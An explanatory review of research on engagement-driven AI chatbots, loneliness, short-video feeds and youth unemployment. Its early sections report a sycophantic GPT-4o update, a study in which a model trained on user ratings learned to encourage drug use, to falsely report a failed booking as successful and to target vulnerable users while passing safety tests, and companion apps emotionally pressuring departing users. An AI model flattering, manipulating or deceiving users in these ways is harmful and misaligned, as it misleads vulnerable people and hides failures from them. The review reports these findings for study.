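On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had responded by changing the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

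The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how ChatGPT used memory and newer data. OpenAI had judged each change an improvement on its own. Its early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also thought the user ratings probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes prefer replies that agree with them.

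The tests before launch mostly looked good, but none of them measured flattery. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the users who tried it seemed to like it. The company later said this was the wrong decision and that it would add tests for flattery and treat personality problems as a reason to block a launch.

The case shows that users' approval, like watch time, can mislead a company about what is good for users. It doesn't show that OpenAI trained ChatGPT to increase the time people spend on it. OpenAI made several changes at once, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. The flattery was strong enough for people to notice within days, but a milder version might have stayed in the product.

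### Training on feedback from vulnerable users

Williams and colleagues had produced a more extreme version of the problem the year before. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by drugs, violence or theft, and rated it well if it encouraged them. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to encourage drug use and to falsely tell users that the booking had worked.

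In the therapy setting, the researchers then made most users give sensible ratings. Even when only 2% rewarded harmful replies, the model learned to recognize these users from background details and behaved normally with everyone else. A company that checks average behavior could easily miss this. The manipulative models often scored no worse than before training on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding safety training made little difference to the harmful behavior. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better, but sometimes led the trained model to manipulate more subtly.

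The simulated vulnerable users were easier to spot than real ones because the researchers had another model write hints into their backgrounds that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. But a lonely person with a long, empty day might also show signs of relying on the chatbot.

OpenAI's update later showed a similar but much milder pattern, with real users and a far larger model. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) also reports a longer trend. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 leading models released between 2023 and 2025 for "relationship-seeking" behavior, such as humor, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of interest in the user. Scores rose by about 0.95 points a year on a scale from 1 to 10. They suspect that this comes from training on people's preferences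 after single conversations, but the trend alone can't establish the cause. Another language model did the scoring, and models released in 2026 may differ.

### Memory, messages and goodbyes

A company can also increase use by changing the app around the model. Memory lets a chatbot refer to earlier conversations, so users don't have to explain their situation again. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned participants to a chatbot with or without memory. Participants clearly noticed the difference, but memory had almost no effect on how much they liked the chatbot or how they felt after a month, though it made them see the chatbot as slightly more like a friend. OpenAI has seen memory make flattery worse in some cases but has no evidence that it does so generally.

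A companion app can also message the user first, for example to ask how an interview went. Such a message works like any other notification, except that it seems to come from someone who cares about the answer. None of the trials described below tested these messages separately.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how companion apps respond when a user says they are leaving. In three sets of real conversations, 12% to 23% of conversations included a goodbye, as did more than half of the longest ones. To audit six popular apps, the researchers had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges and then sent a scripted goodbye, repeating this 200 times per app. They counted replies that put emotional pressure on the user to stay, such as complaints that it was too soon to go.

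| App | Replies with emotional pressure | Carried adverts |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No |
| Character.ai | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

The paper's headline figure of 37% is an average that excludes Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose). The audit doesn't establish that companies trained their chatbots to respond this way. Users write many of Character.ai's characters, and a model may have learned to imitate pleading lovers in fiction. Chai carried adverts but had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps, so adverts alone don't explain the pattern. But any company could find out that its chatbots respond this way, and Flourish shows that the behaviour is avoidable.

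De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person got one of six replies, after which they could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user well | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
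| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Complains that it is too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Begs the user not to go | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

People stayed out of curiosity or anger, and the researchers found no sign that they stayed out of enjoyment. In a sample of conversations that continued after the appeal, three-quarters of users repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely. In the terms of Kleinberg and colleagues' model, these appeals increase moreishness without adding value.

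An extra minute matters little by itself. The participants had no history with the chatbot, so the effect could be larger for someone who has talked to the same companion for months, or smaller for someone who has learned to ignore such appeals. A further experiment found that the tactics can also hurt the companies, because people felt manipulated and were more inclined to quit the app.

### General assistants and companions

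People often seek company or emotional support from general assistants as well as companion chatbots. Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that about a third had used AI for this in the previous year, including 4% who did so daily. Of these users, 68% had used a general assistant such as ChatGPT, and 5% had used a product designed for companionship. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), an interview study of Americans who use chatbots for emotional support, was open to users of both kinds of product, but every participant used a general assistant.

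Companion chatbots may differ from ChatGPT mainly in how long people use them. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure that users spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with ChatGPT.

Public information about training targets varies by company. OpenAI has said that it used thumbs-up ratings as a reward signal and that it looks at usage patterns before a launch. It doesn't name time spent as a reward signal, though it doesn't present its list as complete. In a 2023 paper, Irvine and colleagues, who were engineers working on Chai, described how they tuned its chatbots for engagement. Williams and colleagues cite that paper as an example of the practice. *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) quotes outside researchers who describe a version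 of Replika that ranked possible replies using users' feedback. The farewell audit shows how Character.AI's chatbots behaved in 2025, but it can't show what the company trained them for.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, paid extras and adverts, so more use can bring in more income. But each reply uses computing power that the company must pay for, so heavy use doesn't guarantee a profit. Fang and colleagues cite a figure of 20,000 queries a second for Character.AI, about a fifth of Google Search's volume. The company still filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

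A company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won Character.ai's app, brand and AI models at auction in December with a bid of over $32 million, as *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports. The bid included $24.7 million in cash and covered 21 million user accounts, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The full bid works out to about $1.50 per account for a business once valued at over $1 billion. Disney bid $20 million for other assets, including a licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual property. The app sale still needed court approval in early December.

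This is weak evidence about companion chatbots. Character.AI had settled several lawsuits over teenagers' self-harm and suicide earlier in the year and faced further investigations, so its low price may reflect legal risk more than the value of its users' attention. The case does suggest that heavy use doesn't guarantee a company's survival. In countries where few users can afford a subscription and adverts earn little, covering the cost of long conversations would be even harder.

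The sale also shows what users risk when they depend on a company's chatbot for companionship. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that forty-two attorneys general tried to block the sale because the data included intimate chats. Character.AI says that the service will continue and that user data will move to the new owner, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. Replika users reported something like grief when its maker removed erotic role-play from the app. Someone with few people to talk to would probably feel such a change more.

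### Short-term relief

A conversation with a chatbot can make people feel less lonely straight afterwards. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) tested this in several experiments in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. According to Knowledge at Wharton, 15 minutes with a friendly, empathetic chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. A helpful chatbot without empathy had a smaller effect, and a deliberately useless one had none. Talking to the chatbot also relieved loneliness when people did it every day for a week.

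Feeling less lonely after each chatbot conversation does not necessarily reduce loneliness over time. In a two-week trial, 296 first-year university students either texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day, talked to a supportive chatbot or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026).

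In a longer trial, Lu and Guo randomly assigned 120 severely lonely college students in China either to Replika or to the usual support, which included counselling services and mental health events. Hedrih reports that the Replika group was less lonely after one, three and five months, and also less socially anxious. However, the students followed a detailed plan for using the app and knew which treatment they were getting. The result is better evidence for structured chatbot programmes than for unguided use.

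*Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combined three trials with 190 participants. Its estimate of the effect on loneliness was so imprecise that it was consistent with either a large decrease or a large increase.

### Four-week trials

In the best-known trial, a joint project of MIT and OpenAI, Fang and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person a mode (text, neutral voice or more expressive voice) and a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen).

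*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), in its revised version, found no significant effects from the randomized conditions, although the first version had reported small benefits from voice. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one is better than not using one. On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialized less, and the researchers note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

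In the result that attracted most attention, people who spent longer with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and saw less of other people, even after accounting for where they started on these measures. But participants chose how long to talk, so some may have talked to ChatGPT more because their month was going badly.

OpenAI and MIT also analysed how people use ChatGPT outside the trial. *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds* reports that this analysis, too, linked use to less loneliness but to less contact with people and more dependence, especially among those who chatted for longer. The analysis has the same problem with cause and effect.

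Kirk and colleagues' trial comes closer to testing the effect of tuning. In the trial, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the chatbot with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to a model's internal activity. This made the same model sound either warmer and more interested in a relationship, or cooler and more formal. The table compares the warmer versions with the cooler ones.

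| Measure (0 to 100) | Difference for warmer versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first conversation | +11 |
| How engaging, twentieth conversation | +4 |
| How helpful | No clear difference |
| Sadness when conversations end | +6 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +6 |

The warmer versions lost much of their appeal over the month, while people became more attached to them. Conversations with these versions improved people's mood slightly just afterward, but made no measurable difference to depression, anxiety, loneliness or social connection by the end. About 23% of all participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who used a warmer version instead of a cooler one, one extra person would show this pattern. If they also talked about personal matters, it would be one extra person for every 11.

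A company that picks the version people prefer after one conversation would therefore overestimate how much they will like it later. The most appealing version was only moderately warm, and typical models released in 2025 were already fairly close to it in warmth. The result supports the worry about dependence, but the harm was limited. Most participants did not show the pattern, and the warmer chatbots did not change well-being on average.

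### A larger trial in France

*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) compared using a chatbot with carrying on as usual. The researchers asked half of a large sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. This group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the control group, and ate dinner alone more often. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the study had 12,365 participants and that those assigned to use AI found the conversations pleasant but spent less time in person with friends and family.

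This trial is the strongest evidence that personal conversations with AI can do harm, though the harm may be small. It was designed to detect effects of about 0.06 standard deviations (*Pre-Analysis Plan*, 2026), so even a slight change would show up. The participants also hadn't chosen to start these conversations, and people who seek out a chatbot when they need one may benefit more.

It is unclear how much of the harm came from AI and how much from spending a month thinking about one's problems. Fréget told Osmonbekov that talking to a chatbot about one's problems may prolong rumination or reinforce a grievance, leaving people less inclined to call somebody or go out. A daily diary might do the same. Kirk and colleagues' results make it more plausible that dwelling on problems is harmful, because participants who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than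 those who discussed politics with the same chatbots. If so, an unemployed person might do better to talk to a chatbot about football or the news than about being unemployed.

### A year of use

Month-long trials can't show the effects of using a companion for years. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. By then, 108 had stopped using the app. People who used it more intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, to confide in it more and to use it more for company.

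Those still using it heavily had lower well-being, and less time with other people in person statistically explained most of this link. The effects were tiny, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations for each pathway, compared with 0.19 for becoming unemployed. Nearly two-thirds of the original group did not take part again. The same survey measured later use, time with people and well-being, so people may have turned to the app because they were already seeing fewer friends.

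Another year-long survey, by Folk and Dunn, followed people in four countries. Loneliness tended to come before more use of chatbots for company, and that use tended to come before more loneliness, according to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. Only the first of these patterns appeared with a broader measure of social connection. The researchers warn against strong conclusions.

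### What the trials leave out

None of these trials was designed to compare unemployed people with employed people. About 49% of the participants in Fang and colleagues' trial worked full time, but the rest would include part-time workers, students and retired people as well as the unemployed. Fréget and colleagues planned to compare participants by age, sex, loneliness, relationship status and how often they worked from home, but not by employment. They intend to publish their data, so others could make that comparison if the survey recorded who was out of work.

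The trials also took place mainly in North America and western Europe, with one in China. None was in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa or any other country as poor or as short of jobs. People there may use a different chatbot, talk to it in a second language, or share a phone and have little privacy.

Another gap in the evidence is heavy use. Fang and colleagues' participants averaged just over five minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged 28. An unemployed person could easily spend several hours a day with a companion chatbot. If harm grows with use, the trials may understate it. But a conversation that would replace dinner with friends on a busy day might replace television on an empty one, in which case the trials would overstate the harm.

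### A listener or a substitute for people

The case for chatbots is strongest where there is no therapist and nobody else to talk to. A chatbot can be worth having there without being as good as a professional, because the alternative is usually no help. Text uses little mobile data, and a chatbot is available at night. Some people may find it easier to tell a machine that they have been turned down for another job. In the Chinese trial, Replika helped severely lonely participants more than ordinary student services did, which gives this case some support.

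*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the research, however, finds firmer evidence for chatbots that deliver a structured course of therapy than for open-ended companions. In the French trial, ordinary AI tools made people worse off than doing nothing new. A lack of therapists is therefore a good reason to test a therapy chatbot, but a much weaker reason to assume that a companion app will do the same job.

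Time with a chatbot may replace time with people who could help in finding work. A neighbour may hear that a warehouse is hiring or recommend someone to a supervisor. A chatbot can help with applications and give career advice, but it can't vouch for anyone. This is a serious concern because people in the French trial saw less of friends and family. Where jobs are scarce, who gets hired may depend largely on such contacts.

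None of these trials measured job leads, applications or employment, so the effect of lost contacts on finding work is unknown. It also depends on which contacts people lose. An evening with an employed cousin may lead to a job, while an evening with friends who have also given up looking probably won't, though it may improve everyone's mood. A chatbot could also lead to more contacts if it makes someone less anxious about meeting people, as Replika seemed to do for the Chinese students.

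Job centres or messaging apps could test a cheap alternative to chatbots, based on the Canadian student trial, by pairing unemployed people to text each other once a day. This would use about as little data as a chatbot. The students paired this way became less lonely, and job-seekers might also tell each other about vacancies. First-year students have much in common and are keen to make friends, so the scheme might work less well among people who have been out of work for years.

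## Social media, job search and employment

Unlike the chatbot trials, several studies of short video, phone apps and internet access measure employment or pay. Their results point in different directions.

### How feeds could affect someone's chances of work

An hour of video can replace an hour of job search. It can also make a day at home more pleasant and so raise the reservation wage, as the study of young American gamers estimated.

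If feeds worsen mood, they could also reduce employment among people with plenty of time to search. *Young people and work* (2026), the interim report of a British review led by former health secretary Alan Milburn, reports that over a quarter of young people who neither work nor study (NEETs) said their mental health had stopped them applying for jobs. One in five said it had stopped them attending an interview.

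Feeds can also carry job scams. A scammer advertises easy work from home, then asks for a registration fee or a copy of an identity document. The victim loses money that could have paid for bus fares to interviews, and may distrust the next genuine advert. Recommender systems may make this worse by showing scams to people who watch videos about finding work, since they are the most likely to respond. None of the employment estimates below isolates the effect of scams.

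However, feeds can spread news of vacancies. Kuaishou, the Chinese short-video app, started a recruitment service in 2022. According to China Daily, the service attracts more than 250 million blue-collar workers a month, and over 240,000 companies have advertised jobs on it. That is about 1,000 monthly users for each company, so most visits probably don't end in a job. WorkRise's *Job search and matching* reports that younger job-seekers in the United States are more likely than older ones to look for work online, including on social media. Feeds can also keep people in touch with former colleagues who hear of openings, and can teach skills such as cutting hair or repairing phones.

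Making videos or selling goods on the apps can also bring in money, but the work is often insecure. Zhou and Liu's *Becoming precarious playbour* describes young rural migrants who make Kuaishou videos with no guaranteed hours or income and no labour protection. Semafor reported in June 2026 that the number of livestreamers in China was falling.

### Short video and employment in China

Liao and Huang (2025) provide the most direct evidence in *Impacts of Algorithm-Powered Short Videos on Employment and Mental Health*. They estimate that short video raised employment in China by 7.5%, mainly through part-time jobs, and worsened mental health. They use data from 2012 to 2022 from the China Family Panel Studies, which interview the same people every two years. By 2022, 57% of people watched short videos and 45% watched every day. Viewers spent roughly an hour a day on them.

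People began watching at different times, and the share of viewers varied widely between regions. Liao and Huang use a staggered difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in employment among people who start watching with the change over the same years among people who haven't started. In simplified form,

employed = β·watches + person's usual level + national level that year + other factors

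where β is the effect of watching. Suppose that the share of new viewers with a job rises from 60% to 66%, while the share among non-viewers falls from 60% to 58.5%. The estimated effect is then 6 + 1.5 = 7.5 percentage points. (These shares are invented.)

In Liao and Huang's formula, "watches" is each person's own answer to a survey question, although they describe their analysis as a comparison between regions with different exposure to short video. Anything that leads someone both to start watching and to find a job could therefore look like an effect of short video.

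| Outcome | Sample average | Estimated effect of watching |
|---|---|---|
| At least one hour of paid work last week | 66.2% | +7.5 points |
| Work outside farming | 49.1% | +7.1 points |
| Self-employed | 10.9% | +1.0 point |
| Weekly hours of people with jobs | 46.6 | +0.7 |
| Depression score | – | +0.096 standard deviations |
| Sleep | – | −5 minutes a day |

The 7.5% increase is in percentage points, which means about 11% more people in work. As in official statistics, one hour of work is enough to count as employed, so a person who earned a little from one livestream would qualify.

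Because average working hours hardly rose, Liao and Huang infer that most of the new jobs were part-time. This is weak evidence, as the hours figure comes from comparing the same people at different times when they had a job, so it reveals little about the hours of those who had just started work. Most of the new jobs could still have been part-time.

Self-employment rose by only one point, so people who set up on their own as sellers or creators can account for only a small part of the gain.

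### Reasons to doubt the size of the effect

Some of the other estimates are too large to believe. The same method implies that watching raised monthly household income per person by 456 yuan, or 26% of the average. It also implies that watching raised employment by 27 percentage points among unmarried people but only 4 among married people, and by 18 points among people aged 45 and under but not at all among older people.

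Young people leaving school could produce this pattern. A student might have no job in 2016 or 2018, then have one by 2020 and also watch short videos. The survey didn't ask about short video before 2020, so it can't show whether the job or the watching came first. Liao and Huang found no difference in employment trends before people started watching, but that check would miss students who had no job in any earlier year. They got similar results when they matched viewers with non-viewers of similar age and schooling, which makes age less likely to explain the whole effect. Some people could still have found a job, bought a better phone with their wages and then started watching.

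The estimated employment gains were also nearly the same for people who watched every day (7.7 points) and people who watched less often (6.9 points), even though daily viewers spent about 50 minutes more a day on their phones and the others spent no measurable extra time. This is hard to explain if watching caused the gains. A few useful videos might be enough to help someone find work, but it seems at least as likely that viewers differ from non-viewers in some other way.

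To deal with such differences, Liao and Huang use an instrument, meaning something that changes how much people watch but should not otherwise affect their employment. Their instrument is the number of video agencies in other cities. These agencies manage creators, and their number in China grew from 2,896 in 2019 to 14,233 in 2022. Liao and Huang give more weight to larger and closer agencies, because people tend to prefer videos with a local connection. They exclude agencies in a person's own city, since those might hire local people directly.

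The instrument predicts viewing well, but it gives an employment effect of 29.8 points, four times the main estimate, with a margin of error of about 20 points either way. Some difference is normal, because an instrument measures the effect only on people whose viewing responds to it. A more worrying explanation is that cities near many agencies are also near large, growing cities, which may create jobs regardless of video. If so, the instrument doesn't isolate the effect of video.

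Eleven months later, in a new version of the paper, *Algorithmic Job Creation*, Liao and Huang (2025) cut the estimate by more than half, to about 3 percentage points. They calculate that short video had created 19.8 million jobs in China by 2022. They still find the largest gains among people with little education, low incomes or rural homes, and among mothers, and they still find less sleep, less exercise and lower well-being.

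A small positive effect is plausible, especially in China, where deliveries are cheap and people are used to buying from livestreams. But the main estimate fell from 7.5 to 3 points between versions, so the exact number is unreliable. Applying it to South Africa or Nigeria would be even riskier, because fewer viewers there can afford to buy anything.

### The mental health result

In the first version of their paper, Liao and Huang suggest that mental health worsened because people worked more and rested less. This fits poorly with the evidence that unemployment harms mental health, and with their own results for people over 45, whose depression scores worsened by about 0.08 standard deviations even though their employment did not rise. Watching late at night is a simpler explanation for some of the lost sleep, though the survey can't confirm it.

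*Flick, Click, and Sick* finds a larger harm using a different instrument, which combines 4G coverage and people's mobile internet use before 2016 with the launch of Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, in September 2016. The estimated harm to mental health is 80% as large as that of unemployment. Places with early 4G may differ from others in ways that also affect mood, but this instrument is at least not tied to the later boom in video agencies. If both studies are right, someone who found a job through short video could lose much of the mental health benefit by watching short videos.

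### Grades and first wages

*Digital Distractions with Peer Influence* (Barwick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has better data on phone use. It links records from a Chinese university to students' mobile phone records, covering three year groups for up to four years. The university assigned roommates at random, so some students lived with heavier phone users than others. The study also uses the launch of a blockbuster video game and a rule that restricted gaming by minors, both of which affected some students more than others.

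Barwick and colleagues report that a one-standard-deviation increase in students' app use, about 3.5 hours a day, lowered their grades by 0.36 standard deviations and their wages after graduation by 2.3%. The same increase in roommates' use raised a student's own use by 5.8% and did more than half as much damage as an increase in the student's own use. Location data showed that heavy use took time from studying.

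The wage loss is small for 3.5 hours of use a day. If it is proportional to use, each extra hour a day lowers wages by about 0.7%. The drop in grades may matter more where many graduates compete for each job and employers select by grades. The wage figure does not capture any effect on finding work, because it excludes anyone who did not find a job.

The two Chinese studies are compatible. Liao and Huang found no significant employment gain for people with a degree, the group that includes Barwick and colleagues' students. Short video might lead a rural mother to a few hours of paid work while distracting a student from exams. The student results apply to people who are still building skills, so a 30-year-old who left school long ago has less to lose from such distraction.

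### Fast internet in Africa

Internet access is a broader subject than social media feeds, but it shows how easily an employment effect can shrink. In a 2019 paper, the economists Jonas Hjort and Jonas Poulsen studied undersea cables that brought faster internet to Africa around 2010. They compared places close to the land network with places further away, before and after the cables arrived. Employment rose by 2.2 to 7.7 percentage points in the closer places, depending on the survey, with the lowest figure from South Africa.

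Roodman (2024) reanalysed Hjort and Poulsen's data in *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa*. Hjort and Poulsen had counted a place as connected if it was within about 560 metres of a fibre line. But most Africans get broadband from mobile towers, which reach much further, and a line can pass through a village without serving it. In one of the surveys, the "connected" places had less 3G coverage than the others. With wider zones that better matched real coverage, the average effect fell from 3.6 points to 0.4 or 0.5, with a standard error of 0.7. The true effect could therefore be anywhere from slightly negative to about 2 points.

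These cables arrived before short-video feeds existed, so neither estimate reflects what people now watch. The result still weakens the assumption that getting more people online will by itself create many jobs.

### Hours of search and hours online

To find out whether feeds take time from job search, researchers would need to measure feed use and job search for the same people. They already measure job search quite well. *Duration Dependence and Job Search over the Spell* (2025) uses job-seekers' activity reports to count the jobs they applied for in each month of unemployment, and *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (2026) measures weekly hours of search in a randomized experiment, but neither paper compares job search with time online.

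The experiment shows how much time job search might need. Some job-seekers received a message encouraging them to search for about ten hours a week. The message raised search time by an average of 0.89 hours a week, entirely among people who had been searching for less than ten hours.

Someone who uses social media for five hours a day spends 35 hours a week on it. If they also spend ten hours a week looking for work and sleep eight hours a night, they still have 67 waking hours left. Unless childcare or housework fills those hours, a heavy user is unlikely to be kept from searching by a lack of time. Feeds could still reduce job search by making users tired or lowering their mood, or by always offering something easier to do than starting an application.

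Total phone time would be a poor measure because much job search now happens on phones. Someone watching a Kuaishou recruitment livestream is both using a feed and looking for work. A good test would pay a random half of a group of unemployed people to use feeds less, log which apps everyone used, and count job applications and hires over several months. The *Digital Addiction* experiment showed that payments can reduce use enough to make such a test worthwhile.

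### The Milburn review

The number of young NEETs in Britain passed one million in early 2026 for the first time since 2013, according to Policy Connect (2026). Shortly before his interim report came out, Milburn told The Times that they were "a bedroom generation". He said social media affected their sleep and concentration, and that this was "having an impact on their ability to work" (Newswav, *Scrolling in bedrooms after midnight a driver of youth joblessness*).

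Milburn is more careful in *Young people and work* itself. In the foreword he writes that it would be easier to blame one thing, such as smartphones or benefits, but that the evidence supports no single explanation. The report's own evidence on social media consists mainly of:

- a poll of nearly 1,700 people aged 16 to 24, of whom 62% said social media does more harm than good
- focus groups in which schoolgirls described cyberbullying and a fear of being left out if they logged off
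- a group of ten 12- and 13-year-olds, all of whom said that scrolling kept them up until between midnight and three in the morning.

None of this measures an effect on employment, and the ten children are too young to be NEET. The report also draws on Youth Futures Foundation's *Understanding drivers of recent trends in young people's mental health* (2025), which lists the four best-supported causes of the decline as social media and smartphones, poorer sleep, money worries, and cuts to youth services.

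Milburn's argument therefore depends on two claims, that social media worsens mental health and that poor mental health keeps people out of work. There is good reason to believe the second. One in five British NEETs now report a mental health condition, compared with 7.7% in 2012, although some of the increase could result from being out of work or from greater willingness to report a condition. On the first, the largest trials of leaving social media found very small benefits to mental health, but they lasted weeks and involved adults, while Milburn is concerned with people who have had smartphones since childhood.

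Smartphones alone can't explain why Britain's NEET rate has worsened relative to the rest of Europe. It was close to the European Union average a decade ago, but by 2025 only Romania's was higher. Young people in the rest of Europe got smartphones too, yet the rate fell in other countries. Phones may have done more harm in Britain because mental health care is slow or entry-level jobs are scarce.

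The young people in the report still seem to want work or training. In a survey for the review, 84% of NEETs said they wanted a job, education or training. One man in Wrexham had applied for about 150 apprenticeships, and others spent hours a day on job websites. The number of young people starting apprenticeships had fallen by more than 40%. According to the report, Britain lacks robust evidence on both the causes of the problem and what helps.

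### When one person's lost job is another's gain

Even if feeds make people search less for work, employment may not fall. Suppose ten people want work and there are five jobs. Employers fill all five, one at a time, by drawing from the applications of those still looking, so someone who sends half as many applications as another person is half as likely to be picked in each draw.

| Who halves their search | That person's chance of a job | Chance for each of the others | Jobs filled |
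|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 50% | 5 |
| One person | 30% | 52% | 5 |
| Everyone | 50% | – | 5 |

If ten people compete for five jobs and one spends time scrolling instead of applying, that person's chance of getting a job might fall by 20 percentage points. The other nine would each gain about 2 points, and all five jobs would still be filled. A researcher comparing the scroller with the others would find a 22-point gap and might wrongly conclude that social media feeds destroy jobs. If there were jobs for all ten, less searching could leave some jobs empty for longer, and total employment would fall.

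This kind of displacement can also make feeds look more helpful than they are. If viewers hear about vacancies first and take jobs that non-viewers would have had, Liao and Huang's method counts both the viewers' gain and the non-viewers' loss as a benefit of short video. Their figure of 19.8 million jobs is 3% of 660 million people, so they seem to have treated each viewer's gain as a new job. Someone who starts selling honey by livestream to buyers in another city adds a sixth job to the local five, though perhaps at the expense of a honey seller elsewhere.

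Displacement was complete in the lean season of the Indian experiment on job rationing, when other workers replaced all those who left. Evidence from Pakistan is more encouraging. In *Why Don't Jobseekers Search More*, Field, Garlick and colleagues (2023) changed how people started applications on a job platform, and applications rose by 600%. The extra applications were about as successful as earlier ones and had only limited effects on other job-seekers. The researchers argue that people had been missing good vacancies because starting an application takes mental effort. This suggests that search can do more than reshuffle jobs when employers have openings that suitable people overlook. It is less likely to help where every advert already attracts hundreds of applicants.

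Job-seekers also help each other, which the ten-person example leaves out. *Searching with Friends* (Caria, Franklin and Witte, 2020) studied a programme in Ethiopia that helped randomly chosen people look for work. Those people then shared less information and support with the friends they had been searching with. The friends searched less, and there is suggestive evidence that they were less likely to find jobs. Someone who drifts from job search to a feed might have a similar effect on their friends, and the friends' chances of finding work could then fall instead of rising to 52%.

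Who is unemployed also matters, even when the total number stays the same. If feeds mainly hold back people who are already discouraged, the same people may be out of work year after year. Longer unemployment does more harm, so five people who are out of work for years are likely to suffer more than ten who alternate, with five out of work at any time.

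## Job platforms and AI advice made for job-seekers

Products built to help people find work don't always do so. Teaching young people in South Africa to use LinkedIn raised employment by 7 percentage points, but signing graduates up to a job portal in India lowered it by 9 points. Researchers are now running similar trials of career chatbots, but they haven't yet reported whether users in the main trials found jobs.

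### LinkedIn training in South Africa

LinkedIn is a social media site where people list their skills and work history, look up employers and search for jobs. *LinkedIn(to) Job Opportunities* (Wheeler, Garlick and colleagues, 2022) studied 1,638 young job-seekers in four South African cities. All were taking a full-time course of six to eight weeks run by the Harambee Youth Employment Accelerator, a social enterprise. The training was mostly for call-centre work. The researchers randomly chose 15 of the 30 classes to spend about four hours of the course on LinkedIn. Students in those classes learned to build a profile, get a recommendation from their course manager and look up employers.

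At the end of the course, 77% of participants in the LinkedIn classes had jobs, compared with 70% in the other classes. The gap was 8.1 percentage points after six months and 6.9 after a year, although 40% of participants did not answer the final survey. The training cost about $48 per person, adjusted for local prices.

This result took little time on LinkedIn. During the course, the training raised average use from 0.6 to 1.7 hours a week, which is about 6% of the time South African internet users report spending on social media.

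It is less clear how LinkedIn helped. The trained students turned more of their applications into job offers, perhaps because they had read more about the employers. They rarely applied for jobs through LinkedIn, and several employers told Wheeler and colleagues they didn't use LinkedIn profiles in hiring.

The students came from poor families and 62% had never worked, but they had passed Harambee's tests, and Harambee had long-standing links with employers. Even without LinkedIn training, 70% found work, in cities where youth unemployment was about 40%. The training might help much less for people who haven't taken a course like Harambee's.

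### The Indian portal that lowered employment

Kelley, Ksoll and Magruder (2024), in *How do digital platforms affect employment and job search?*, tested Job Shikari, a portal that sent text messages about jobs such as data entry and telephone sales. In 2015 they randomly divided 2,662 graduates of Indian vocational courses into three groups. They registered two groups on the portal and left the third alone. One registered group received an average of 1.6 job messages, while the other, which had priority on the portal without knowing it, received 19.

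Over roughly the next year, employment was 9.2 percentage points (about 30%) lower in the group with few messages than in the unregistered group. It was 4.8 points lower in the priority group.

Kelley and colleagues think registration raised people's hopes, leading some to turn down ordinary jobs and wait for better ones. The graduates were already too optimistic. On average they wanted at least 12,000 rupees a month, 20% more than the graduates with jobs were earning. The portal's jobs paid about 10,000, and nearly all were in or near Delhi, while the graduates lived all over India.

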